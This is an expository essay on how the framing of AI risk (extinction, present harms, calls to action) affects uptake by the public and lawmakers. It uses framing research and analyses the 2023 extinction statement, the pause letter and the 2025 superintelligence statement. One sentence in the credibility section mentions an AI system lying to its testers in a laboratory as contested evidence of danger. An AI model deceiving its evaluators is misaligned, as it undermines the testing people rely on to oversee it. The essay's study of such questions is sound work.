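# How the framing of AI risk affects its uptake by policymakers and the public

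## What a frame is and what counts as uptake

Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue to present and which to leave out. Every speaker does it, deliberately or not, and social scientists have spent decades measuring how much it changes what audiences think. Researchers, campaign groups, companies and politicians frame the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) differently, and they disagree about which framing citizens and lawmakers will take seriously.

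Take a single warning, that companies are building AI systems more capable than anyone knows how to control. A campaigner could put it to a voter like this:

- A few companies are racing to build machines they cannot control, and they are gambling with everyone's lives to do it.
- Government inspectors certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. They should test powerful AI systems before companies release them.
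- Your representative votes on AI safety this month. Call the office today.

Each version expresses the same worry. The line about racing companies gives the voter someone to blame, while the aircraft comparison proposes a policy without blaming anyone. The request to call takes the danger and the policy for granted and would take ten minutes of the voter's time. A voter might like the aircraft comparison and resent the accusation, or accept both and still not call.

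### Frames in texts and frames in heads

The sociologist Erving Goffman built *Frame Analysis* (1974) around a question that people face in any situation, "what is it that's going on here?" (Persson, *Framing Social Interaction*, 2019). Two men shoving each other on a pavement might be fighting, playing or rehearsing a scene, and a passer-by who settles on one answer interprets everything that follows accordingly. Goffman used the word "frame" for the basic principles by which people organise such answers.

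Researchers who study politics and the media mostly use a narrower definition. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defined framing as selecting certain aspects of a situation and making them "more salient" in a text (easier to notice, understand and remember) in a way that promotes a particular reading. A frame can have four functions: defining a problem, identifying its cause, passing moral judgement and suggesting a remedy. In Entman's example, American reporters during the cold war treated certain foreign civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and commended American support for the other side.

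A frame need not have all four parts. The line about racing companies has a problem, a cause and a strong judgement, but no remedy. The request to call a representative fits Entman's scheme badly, since it only asks the listener to do something and adds nothing about the danger. Sociologists who study protest count the call to action as a framing task separate from diagnosis and remedy, according to the review by Benford and Snow (2000), *Framing Processes and Social Movements*.

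A speaker's omissions can matter as much as their words. Entman observed that before the first Gulf War, American news offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war soon, or sanctions first with war likely later. Political elites had tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation, so reporters did not treat it as news. As a result, few people took up the idea, and the elites felt no pressure to consider it.

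The cause a writer names also affects the remedy proposed for AI's harms. In *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities*, Smith, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used Entman's functions to classify 28 articles and reports written for the public, and compared them with 91 research papers on the same subject. Those writing for the public traced the harm to historical and systemic forces. The researchers mostly traced it only as far as biased data, and so recommended technical fixes. The study did not measure how readers responded.

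A frame is a way of presenting a topic. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, complains that some studies of technology news claim to find frames but only list topics. The two are easy to confuse with AI because people already divide the debate by kind of risk. Present harms are those people already feel or can see coming soon, such as job loss, biased decisions, or chatbots that hurt children. Misuse means people using AI for attacks, fraud or propaganda. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human wishes in ways nobody can reverse, with human extinction as the worst outcome. A speaker can frame each of these topics in several ways, for example as corporate recklessness or as the result of a race between nations. When campaigners speak of an "extinction frame" or a "present-harm frame", they mean a message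 that leads with that harm. Which harm to emphasize is only one of the choices a speaker makes in framing the message.

Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes frames in communication, the words and images a speaker uses, from frames in thought, what a person considers relevant to the matter. A framing effect occurs when the speaker's frame shapes the listener's or, more broadly, when the way someone presents an issue changes an audience's beliefs, preferences or actions. Framing effects don't always occur. Entman pointed out that readers can remember a passing remark deep in a text if it fits ideas they already hold, and can miss a point the writer repeats if it doesn't. Finding the extinction frame in a thousand news stories therefore doesn't show that readers think about AI in those terms.

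### Equivalence and emphasis

In the best-known framing experiment, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) asked students in classrooms at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. Of 152 students who read about lives saved, 72 percent preferred the programme that would save 200 people for certain, and 28 percent preferred a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another 155 students read the same options described as deaths: 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Of these, 22 percent chose the certain option and 78 percent chose the gamble.

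Support for the same programme fell by 50 points when its outcome was described as 400 of 600 people dying instead of 200 being saved. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life counts for a little less than the one before. "Saved" sets the reference point at 600 dead, and "die" sets it at nobody dead. Suppose, for illustration, that felt value grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 for certain is then worth about 14 and a one-third chance of saving 600 about 8, so people prefer the certain option. Measured as losses, 400 certain deaths weigh about 20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths about 16, so they prefer the gamble.

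Druckman calls this an equivalency framing effect (more commonly, equivalence framing), in which the wordings differ but the facts are logically the same. Another example is describing an economic programme as bringing either 95 percent employment or 5 percent unemployment.

Emphasis frames stress different relevant considerations, so they are not logically equivalent. The audience weighs the considerations it is shown. Entman cites a survey example from the AIDS epidemic, in which a majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

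Nearly all the arguments about how to present AI risk are about emphasis. Campaigners mostly argue over whether to lead with extinction or with jobs, which are different risks. Researchers could also test equivalent wordings of the same risk, such as a one-in-ten chance of disaster and a nine-in-ten chance of avoiding it. The focus on emphasis is not unique to AI. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman found almost nothing in the large political science literature on framing that tests equivalent wordings on actual problems and possible solutions.

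So the dramatic reversal of 1981 is a poor guide to how much a change of emphasis will help an AI message. It also has too much influence on the moral argument about framing. If people's choices flip between two descriptions of the same fact, their reasoning has gone wrong, but a voter who cares more about AI after hearing about its effect on children may simply have heard a good reason. Druckman reviewed the evidence and found isolated cases of incompetence, but concluded that citizens generally use frames sensibly.

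Graves-Sandriman reports that three media scholars, Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar, consider definitions of framing built on salience "too loose to have practical value". This objection is strong for AI messages, because a text about extinction and a text about job losses differ in subject, facts, emotional pitch and often length, and any of these could explain why readers respond differently.

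### What framing is not

Defining framing partly means distinguishing it from related concepts, and new information is the hardest of these to separate. Suppose a voter's opinion of a proposed AI law is the sum of its scores on each consideration, with each score multiplied by the weight the voter gives that consideration. The law scores +4 on safety and −2 on cost. With equal weights of 0.5, the total is +1 and the voter mildly favours the law. An opponent who talks only about cost may shift the weights to 0.2 for safety and 0.8 for cost. The total falls to −0.8, and the voter now opposes the law without having changed any belief about it. This is pure emphasis framing, which changes only the weights. New information changes the scores. If the voter learns that the law would cost half as much as expected, the cost score moves from −2 to −1 and the total rises to +1.5 at the original equal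 weights.

Real messages usually both inform readers and shift emphasis. A warning that leads with extinction may be how a reader first learns that any scientist takes the idea seriously, and the reader's opinion may then change because of that new information. Coppock (2016), in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, ran 20 survey experiments on political persuasion and found that people of all backgrounds and ideologies shift their views a little in the direction of the information they receive. In a review of the framing literature, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) go further and describe framing effects themselves as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. The distinction matters for prediction because information loses its force once the audience has it, while a shift in emphasis can keep influencing people who already know the facts. An experimenter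 can partly separate the two processes by giving every group the same facts and changing only which comes first, or by asking afterwards what people believe as well as what they support.

The speaker is another confound. The sentence "this technology could kill us all" may affect people differently when it comes from a protester than when it comes from the head of an AI company. Researchers have to vary the words and the speaker independently to separate their effects. *Is it the Message or the Messenger?* (Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst, 2023) did this with party leaders' statements on immigration. An AI study that attributes one message to a famous scientist and another to nobody cannot separate the effect of the message from the effect of the scientist.

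Repetition is harder to classify, because Entman lists it, along with placement and familiar symbols, among the ways a writer can make something salient. Repetition within a single text is therefore part of framing, but repetition across a campaign is closer to a measure of how much exposure the audience gets. If one group spends ten times as much on advertising as its rival, the wider reach of its slogan is little evidence of how effective the wording is.

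### The ladder of uptake

Uptake is how far a message gets with its audience. It has several stages, so "the message worked" can mean very different things.

| Rung | What a researcher can ask or count |
|---|---|
| Notice | Does the person recall hearing about the risk? |
| Belief | Does the person think the claim is true? |
| Concern | How worried is the person? |
| Policy preference | Does the person support a particular measure? |
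| Issue salience | Where does AI rank among all public problems? |
| Action | Did the person call, sign, donate, or vote on it? |
| Law | Did a legislature pass the measure? |

Imagine a father who reads that chatbots have encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. He remembers the article, believes it, worries about his daughter, and tells a pollster that he supports age checks. Asked to name the country's most important problem, he says prices. At the election he votes on prices. The message succeeded on four rungs and stopped at issue salience, and a legislator who reads only the poll on age checks will overestimate how much he minds if nothing happens. (Issue salience, the rank of a whole subject in someone's mind, is a different thing from the salience in Entman's definition, which is the prominence of a detail in a message.)

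The stages of uptake do not always happen in order. Someone may sign a petition because a friend asks them to, and a legislature may pass an AI law that few voters have heard of. Uptake among lawmakers has its own stages. A senator can believe a warning and sponsor a bill without ever using their influence to get it a vote.

Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. The finding concerns politics broadly rather than AI, but it is a reason to expect that a frame which changes what people tell pollsters will often not change what they do.

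### What each kind of evidence can show

A poll asks a sample of people the same questions at one time. A good poll can show how many people give a certain answer to a certain wording, and repeated polls with the same wording can show a trend. Neither can show that a message caused the answers. The wording is itself a frame. Druckman cites surveys from the mid-1970s in which 44 to 48 percent of Americans would "not allow" a communist to give a speech, while about 22 percent would "forbid" it. Question order also affects answers. In an older survey, 36 percent would let communist reporters work in the United States, but 73 percent would if first asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters. Entman imagined an issue that draws 40, 50 or 60 percent approval depending on the frame, and doubted that anyone could identify the public's "real" view among the three.

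AI polls have all these problems, and their questions also concentrate on a few levels of uptake. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. The vast majority of questions in public opinion surveys asked what people know or judge to be the case. Far fewer asked what people feel or do, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that neither follows directly from what people think.

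Survey experiments are the main tool for showing that a message causes a change. Researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, so that the groups differ only by chance and in what they read, and then compare their answers. It is easy to overlook the need for a group that reads nothing on the subject. Without one, a researcher can learn that message A beat message B and miss that both did worse than no message. The artificial setting can also exaggerate a frame's effect. Druckman, Fein and Leeper point out that participants are captive and read whatever the experimenter supplies, while a citizen at home could stop reading. Most participants also see only one side, and Amsalem and Zoizner found small effects in the more realistic studies that included competing frames. Experiments can understate a frame's effect too. If everyone has already met the frame in the news, reading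 it again may change nothing, however much it changed their views the first time.

Campaigns and market researchers often use MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling, to rank messages. Participants see a few messages at a time, pick the most and least compelling, and repeat this with other sets until the researcher can rank the whole list. This forces a choice, whereas a rating scale would let people call everything "very convincing". The simplest score is the number of times people picked a message as best, minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. A message that appeared 1,000 times, with 400 best votes and 150 worst, scores 0.25. Since every set produces one best vote and one worst vote, the scores add up to zero if each message appears equally often. A high score therefore means only that a message did better than the others on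 the list, and even a list of weak messages has a winner. Participants are also judging what sounds compelling, and it takes an experiment to find out whether the winner would change more minds.

The choice of which messages to test matters even more because campaigning organisations run much of the message testing on AI. They choose the messages and decide which results to publish.

A field trial randomly assigns people or offices to receive different messages in ordinary life rather than in a survey. A group might send one letter to a random half of a set of legislative offices and another letter to the rest, then count the replies. This measures action directly, and recipients can throw the letter away, as they could in a real campaign. But effects on behaviour tend to be small, so a trial needs many recipients to detect them, and a national legislature has a limited number of offices.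 The result also depends on timing, since a letter that fails in a quiet month might succeed a week after a scandal.

The top rung, legislation, is mostly out of reach of experiments because researchers can't randomly assign parliaments to pass laws. The remaining evidence is the campaign record, which consists of meetings held, signatures gathered, statements by lawmakers, and bills passed or dropped. Of these kinds of evidence, it is the only one that covers law directly, but it is also the weakest for establishing cause. If a bill passes after a group stops talking about extinction and starts talking about children, the reason may be the new message, but it may also be an election, a lawsuit, or a committee chair who already wanted the bill. Campaigners also have reasons to remember their message as the cause, and its failures with other offices leave fewer records.

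## Diagnosis, remedy and call to action

The line about racing companies, the aircraft comparison and the request to call a representative match the three "core framing tasks" that the sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford set out in 1988. Diagnostic framing means saying what is wrong and who or what is to blame. Prognostic framing means saying what should be done about it. Motivational framing means giving people a reason to act themselves, and now.

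Snow and Benford wanted to explain protest movements, whose organisers need people to turn up as well as agree. Diagnosis and remedy mostly win agreement. The call to action has to get people "from the balcony to the barricades", as Benford and Snow put it. On the ladder of uptake, that is the step from policy preference to action.

There is some evidence that a clear diagnosis and remedy help a movement get results. Cress and Snow compared 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities, looking at each group's organisation, tactics, political surroundings and framing. Six combinations of conditions led to gains, and a well-developed diagnosis or remedy appeared in more of them than any other condition. Benford and Snow, who report the finding, don't think one study settles the matter. Groups with capable leaders may explain themselves well but win for other reasons.

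### Who or what is to blame

People need some idea of a problem's source before they can direct their efforts at it, and they can agree on the problem without agreeing on the source. During the 1980s Benford studied American groups that all feared nuclear war but quarrelled bitterly over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the arms industry, capitalism, an outdated system of rival states, the United States, the Soviet Union or both superpowers. People could blame a similar list of causes for AI risk.

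People can also blame one party and be angry at another. Klandermans and colleagues surveyed Dutch farmers who held the European Union responsible for their troubles but were angry at the Dutch government, or at politics in general. Similarly, a copywriter who loses her work to a chatbot might blame an AI company but be furious with her employer. She would agree with a campaign for a law on AI companies but put little effort into supporting it.

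Many diagnoses include an injustice claim, meaning a claim that an authority is wronging identifiable people. The sociologist William Gamson argued that every frame for collective action contains one. Benford and Snow found little support for this as a general rule, since religious and self-help movements can do without one. They did find injustice claims common in movements for political or economic change, a category that includes campaigns for AI laws.

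The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom a facial recognition system misidentified, is easy to present as an injustice, because it has a named victim and a police force that wronged him. Extinction is harder to present this way, because its victims are in the future and it might come about through an accident that nobody wanted. In a 2025 Waging Nonviolence article, *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a writer from the research group Social Change Lab argued that grievances about AI were too scattered to sustain a movement, and that people were more infatuated with the technology than afraid of it.

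Campaigners can get around this by objecting that the public hasn't consented to the risk. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, does so in its campaign against superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes co-founder Anthony Aguirre: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." On this view, the companies are wronging people today by exposing them to a danger without permission, even if the disaster never comes. Listeners still have to believe that there is some danger.

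The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The institute's poll found that 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. The 95 percent appears to be everyone else in the poll, regardless of their views on a race.

### What should be done

A remedy consists of a goal and a plan for reaching it, and allies can disagree about either. American opponents of the death penalty eventually formed two wings. Abolitionists wanted to end capital punishment, while litigators focused on saving individual clients. Both wings believed executions were wrong, and they continued to work together.

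Benford and Snow describe remedies as one of the main points on which groups within a movement differ. Because their evidence is a set of case studies, it doesn't establish that splits over remedies outnumber splits over blame, and the disarmament groups fought hard over blame. But there are good reasons to expect splits over remedies. One diagnosis is usually compatible with several remedies. A software executive can easily agree that AI is dangerous, but a licensing rule would cost him money, and his company might lose its lead in a pause. Pursuing a remedy also requires decisions about tactics, such as whether to accept a weak bill this year or hold out for a strong one.

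Suppose 100 experts all accept that AI could cause a catastrophe. Sixty of them favour a pause, 50 favour licences and 40 favour an international agency. If these opinions are unrelated, only 12 of the 100 favour all three (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12). A letter demanding all three would lose most of the people who agree about the danger. In practice, many people will sign a text they only mostly believe, but each added demand gives somebody a reason to decline.

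Benford used the term "frame resonance disputes" for disagreements within a movement over how to present an issue to mobilise the most people. They are separate from disputes over blame or remedy. Two campaigners who want the same AI law for the same reasons can still disagree about whether to emphasise the risk of extinction or risks to children.

### Reasons to act

*You Could Be the 100th Monkey* (Benford, 1993) draws on four years of fieldwork in the nuclear disarmament movement to identify four "vocabularies of motive", the kinds of reasons activists gave one another and recruits for taking part. These are severity (how bad the danger is), urgency (how soon people must act), efficacy (the belief that acting will help) and propriety (the belief that acting is a duty). A speaker at a rally about AI might say that the technology could kill everyone, that companies may build it within a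 few years, that a dozen calls can get a legislator's attention, and that parents owe it to their children to try.

Severity is the easiest of these to find in writing about extinction. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, David Krueger (2026) argues that all other work on making society resilient is pointless if humanity dies out. He is a machine learning professor who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about AI.

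These reasons can work against each other. Benford found that activists who stressed how terrible and how near nuclear war was came to feel less able to prevent it. That could weaken their motive to act, if motive is the stakes multiplied by the difference a person expects to make. Someone who puts the stakes at 10 and their own influence at 0.2 has a motive of 2. If speeches about a huge danger and an unstoppable race convince them that the stakes are 20 and their influence is 0.05, their motive falls to 1.

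The disarmament activists overcame the problem by talking more about duty. Duty is added separately in the arithmetic, so it still counts when a person thinks their own influence is close to zero. Someone who thinks decent people protest against nuclear weapons will go to the march even if they don't expect it to succeed.

Benford studied a single movement, and the people who lost confidence were the activists who spread the warnings. A member of the public who hears one grim message about AI may respond differently. A message can also convey both severity and efficacy, since some terrible dangers are easy to prevent. A smoke alarm advertisement, for example, can frighten viewers and still leave them confident that they know what to do.

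### Four texts about AI

Four public texts show how much writers leave out. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, is one sentence long. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023 and the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The fourth text is a short comment in which the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, as a signatory of the 2025 statement, mentions harm to children.

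| Text | Diagnosis | Remedy | Call to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence statement, 2023 | AI could cause extinction; no cause or culprit | A "global priority"; no specific measure | None |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Labs are racing to build systems that nobody can control | Labs stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months | An urgent demand on the labs; the public can sign |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | In the preamble only: companies aim to build AI that outperforms everyone | Prohibition until two conditions hold | The public can sign |
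| Gordon-Levitt's comment, 2025 | Technology companies profit from AI that imitates people and grooms children | Implied: build specific, useful tools instead | None |

The signatories of the one-sentence statement hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They don't explain how extinction would happen, who would be responsible or what anyone should do now. The organisers left these details out deliberately. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the particular risks and how to prevent them, and that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message.

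The sentence's brevity suited another purpose, which the preamble describes as creating "common knowledge", so that worried experts would know that others were worried too. Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared raising it would harm their careers. A statement signed by several hundred respected people could help overcome that reluctance even if it proposed no policy.

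More than 350 people in the field signed the sentence, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI had faulted the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". According to Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, the lack of detail appealed to these executives, because the sentence made their technology sound powerful and committed them to nothing. Hendrycks's explanation and Meyer's are compatible, since a professor who dislikes licensing and an executive who dislikes all constraints could both sign comfortably.

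Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, could sign the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, but he could not have turned it into a bill, because it contained nothing for lawmakers to define, prohibit, fund or inspect. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded that his government was looking at it very carefully. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks offered part of a remedy by drawing an analogy with international cooperation on nuclear weapons and calling for guardrails and new institutions. These proposals gave policy a direction but no specific content.

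The pause letter gives a much fuller diagnosis. It describes laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race" to build digital minds that even their creators can't reliably control. It asks whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, and perhaps one day replace humans altogether, and it objects to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". The letter therefore points to two causes, the race and the fact that nobody elected these leaders. If the race is the cause, the leaders are partly trapped in it, and a pause that every company joins would free them. But a pause that the leaders arrange among themselves would still leave the decision in their hands. The letter's fallback, a moratorium imposed by governments, fits the complaint about unelected leaders better.

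The remedy is specific enough to attack. Nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute was already defending it in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It responded to the concern that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that, and that nobody wins by launching uncontrollable systems. To clarify what "more powerful than GPT-4" means, it suggested a limit on the computation used to train a system. Benford and Snow note that opponents' attacks put a movement on the defensive but often make it spell out its remedy, and the clarification about GPT-4 is a small example.

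The institute also appealed to efficacy by citing a precedent. In the 1970s scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, and at the 1975 Asilomar conference they agreed on rules for resuming the work safely. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because the AI pause would have needed commercial rivals to stop.

The Future of Life Institute counts 31,810 signatories to the pause letter, far more than signed the one-sentence statement, but few of them came from the leading laboratories. The shorter text won a different kind of support rather than more of it. The comparison can't isolate the effect of brevity, because the pause letter also asked the laboratories to stop, which is reason enough for their chiefs not to sign.

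The 2025 statement nearly reverses the emphasis of the 2023 sentence. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable and strong public support. The danger appears only in the preamble, which lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to national security and possible extinction. Such a list may widen the coalition. Gerhards and Rucht studied two West German protest campaigns of the late 1980s and proposed that a frame covering more problems can reach more groups, provided people find the connection between the problems plausible.

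By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures. Early signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. So proposing a specific remedy doesn't always shrink a coalition. It probably helped that the prohibition would fall on a few companies and on systems that didn't yet exist, so most signatories gave up nothing. None of the people the institute highlighted in its announcement ran a leading AI company.

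The proposed remedy is also less definite than it looks, because it does not specify who would impose the prohibition or who would certify the scientific consensus. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while Tegmark said that experts wanted to ban superintelligence. Bloomberg presented it as a ban in the headline *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The preamble describes superintelligence as beating all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the announcement says "most". A legislator drafting the prohibition would have to choose between these definitions, and the choice could decide which systems are illegal.

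Of the four comments, Gordon-Levitt's is the clearest about who is to blame. He asked whether AI needs to "groom our kids", turn everyone into "slop junkies" and earn fortunes from advertising, and he claimed that this is what technology companies mean by superintelligence. A parent can picture the harm and knows whom to resent. But the prohibition he was endorsing wouldn't help her, because it covers future systems and wouldn't affect today's chatbots. He also didn't suggest anything she could do to protect her own child.

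In March 2026, the Future of Life Institute announced a programme closer to that parent's problem, when Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on harm from AI companion apps. The plan was to train crisis counsellors and create a statewide form for reporting harm. The form is a modest remedy, but it gives affected families something they can do in a few minutes.

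### When the builder gives the warning

Diagnosis normally separates the people who raise the alarm from the people at fault. That separation broke down in 2023, when the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement warning of extinction while, as Roose described them, racing to build the technology faster than their competitors. It is hard to imagine them signing a statement about reckless AI companies, but this one named no culprit, so they and their critics could both sign it.

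A listener who believes the warning can blame several things, most obviously the company, which could stop. The company's best answer is that competition is the cause, and that stopping alone would achieve little because its rivals would carry on. The Future of Life Institute, a critic of the industry, accepted much of this in 2023 when it suggested that the laboratories would like a pause but felt pressure to continue. But every competitor can give the same answer, and if they all blame the race, no company is held responsible for its part in it.

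Altman told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that AI "can go quite wrong", called for government intervention, and supported licences for the makers of the most advanced models. His position is consistent if competition is the problem, because only a rule that binds every company removes the pressure. It also makes the government responsible for acting next. The linguist Emily Bender responded to the one-sentence statement, which named no culprit, by urging concern about the real harms that corporations and the people in them were already doing in the name of AI, as Meyer reported.

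Specialists also find it hard to decide who is responsible for AI's effects on society. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) identifies this as one of four recurring mental difficulties in interviews with 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. The three-task scheme can't determine who deserves the blame, but it suggests checking whether the remedy a company proposes in its warning would constrain that company.

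### When the remedy comes before the diagnosis

Many readers of the pause letter did not believe that anyone was close to building a dangerous AI. In its published answers, the institute told people who considered human-level AI to be hype, "That's OK", and offered them other reasons for concern. It noted that criminals could misuse existing systems, that researchers had shown a drug-design model could produce new biochemical weapons, and that one man had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

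These reasons support concern about AI, but they don't all support the same pause. The institute proposed halting the training of systems larger than GPT-4 and leaving existing products alone. Someone persuaded only by the suicide would want changes to the chatbot the man used. If advocates change the diagnosis but keep the remedy, listeners may agree that something is wrong but see no connection to the proposal. Worse, listeners who dislike the remedy may start to doubt the danger.

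A campaign can present a remedy before a diagnosis when the remedy makes sense under several diagnoses. Inspection before release is a good candidate, because people who fear extinction and people who fear for teenagers can both support it. But they would want inspectors to look for different things, so when a legislator has to list what inspectors check, the campaign will face the argument it avoided at the start.

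## Why some frames resonate and others do not

Two campaigns can each name a culprit, propose a remedy and ask people to phone their representative, yet one draws a crowd and the other doesn't. Snow and Benford attribute the difference to frame resonance, the fit between a frame and its audience. A frame resonates, they say, when people find it credible and when it connects with what already matters to them. They call this connection relative salience, which is different from issue salience, the rank of a subject among public problems. Benford and Snow divide credibility and relative salience into three parts each.

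### Credibility

A frame is consistent when a group's claims agree with one another and with the group's conduct. Operation Rescue, an American anti-abortion group, called its protests nonviolent but used tactics that broke with nonviolent tradition. A study cited by Benford and Snow found that this mismatch limited the group's chances of wider support. Heads of AI companies who warn of extinction while continuing to build AI have a similar problem.

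Campaigners can also look inconsistent, whether they obey the law or break it. Members of the protest group Stop AI have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. PauseAI, an international campaign group, says Stop AI's founders started it because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal action, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Polite letters seem half-hearted if AI might kill everyone, but breaking the law seems at odds with demanding that companies obey new laws.

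Empirical credibility is how well a frame seems to fit events in the world, and the audience decides what counts as evidence. Benford and Snow give the extreme case of the Heaven's Gate sect, whose members killed themselves because they believed that a spacecraft following a comet would take them to heaven. Hardly anyone else found their evidence convincing. Most people would accept a chatbot's messages to a teenager who later harmed himself as evidence of the risks of chatbots, but campaigners who warn of extinction can offer only events that might be early signs of it. If an AI system lies to its testers in a laboratory, a worried researcher sees a warning, while a sceptic sees the kind of fault that testing is meant to find.

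Audiences also judge the speaker. In the 1980s Benford saw peace groups recruit former defence insiders, such as Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg, to make their claims look more credible. The closest AI equivalent is the employee who resigns. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led the safeguards research team at the AI company Anthropic, told his colleagues in an open letter that "The world is in peril". His old job makes that warning more credible than the same words from a stranger. But Sharma went on to say that the peril came from a series of connected crises as well as from AI, so a campaigner who quotes only those five words is using his standing to support a narrower claim than he made.

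Opponents also attack the credibility of people who warn about AI risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning people use when they argue about AI risk, includes a speaker who attributed talk of extinction to men's anxiety about losing status to smarter machines. This argument doesn't address the evidence for extinction risk, but it gives listeners a reason to ignore the people presenting it.

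### Relative salience

Centrality is how essential a frame's values and beliefs are to the lives of its audience. Nearly everyone values the survival of humanity, but few people organise their day around it, while a parent may organise most of the day around a child. A warning about extinction is therefore highly central if "essential" means what people would say matters most, but a warning about children is more central if it means what governs their decisions. Benford and Snow's definition leans towards the second meaning, though they admit that nobody had directly tested how much centrality matters to successful mobilisation.

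A frame can resonate because it fits people's everyday experience, a quality called "experiential commensurability". A copywriter who has lost clients to a chatbot needs no explanation of how AI threatens jobs. Experience can also lead people to reject a frame. Many Czech women rejected feminist arguments in the 1990s because the communist state had already imposed a version of women's equality on them, which meant a full-time job on top of the housework. Similarly, someone who has used a chatbot every day for two years, for recipes and awkward emails, has a lot of experience suggesting that AI is obliging and harmless.

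The last part, narrative fidelity, is how well a frame fits the stories an audience already knows. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined 300,000 words of talk about AI by politicians, officials, companies, advocates, academics and the public in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Stories of journeys, races, wars and building dominated. A race has a winner, so anyone who proposes a pause appears to be proposing to lose. This helps to explain why the counter-frame "China will win the race" is so easy to understand. Stone argues that companies choose their stories deliberately and advocates mostly don't, which leaves the public thinking in the industry's terms. Because the study samples only what people say, it can't establish whether race stories change anyone's mind.

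### What science fiction does to a warning

Almost everyone knows a story in which machines turn on the people who made them, so a campaigner who warns of extinction doesn't have to show that it is conceivable. Films should therefore make the warning fit better with stories people already know, and they may also have changed what viewers believe. Polletta and Chen (2011), in *Narrative and Social Movements*, review experiments in which readers who became absorbed in a story noticed fewer "false notes" in it and reported beliefs closer to those the story implied. Research also suggests that such changes last and sometimes grow.

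The same films lower the warning's empirical credibility, because people remember first meeting the idea there. Two speakers in *Why They Disagree* argue that fiction and culture have conditioned people to fear AI. A sceptic who takes this view can dismiss the warning without examining the evidence, because people conditioned this way would be afraid even if there were none.

Films may also change what the audience thinks the warning is. Polletta and Chen describe activists "bedeviled" by listeners who turned every new story into a familiar one, whatever the activists said. If a researcher warns that a company could lose control of a system that very competently pursues the wrong goal, a listener who has seen the films may hear that robots will come to hate us, and reasonably ask for evidence of that. The listener may also pick up the film's remedy, usually a brave individual with a weapon,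 which does little to build support for inspections. Polletta and Chen write about stories in general, so their work supports these effects on AI warnings only indirectly.

### Four ways to bring a frame and an audience together

A poor fit between a frame and its audience need not be permanent. *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Burke Rochford et al., 1986) uses studies of religious, peace and neighbourhood movements to examine how a person's interests and beliefs come to match an organisation's goals. It treats some form of this match, which it calls frame alignment, as necessary for taking part, and describes four ways to achieve it: bridging, amplification, extension and transformation.

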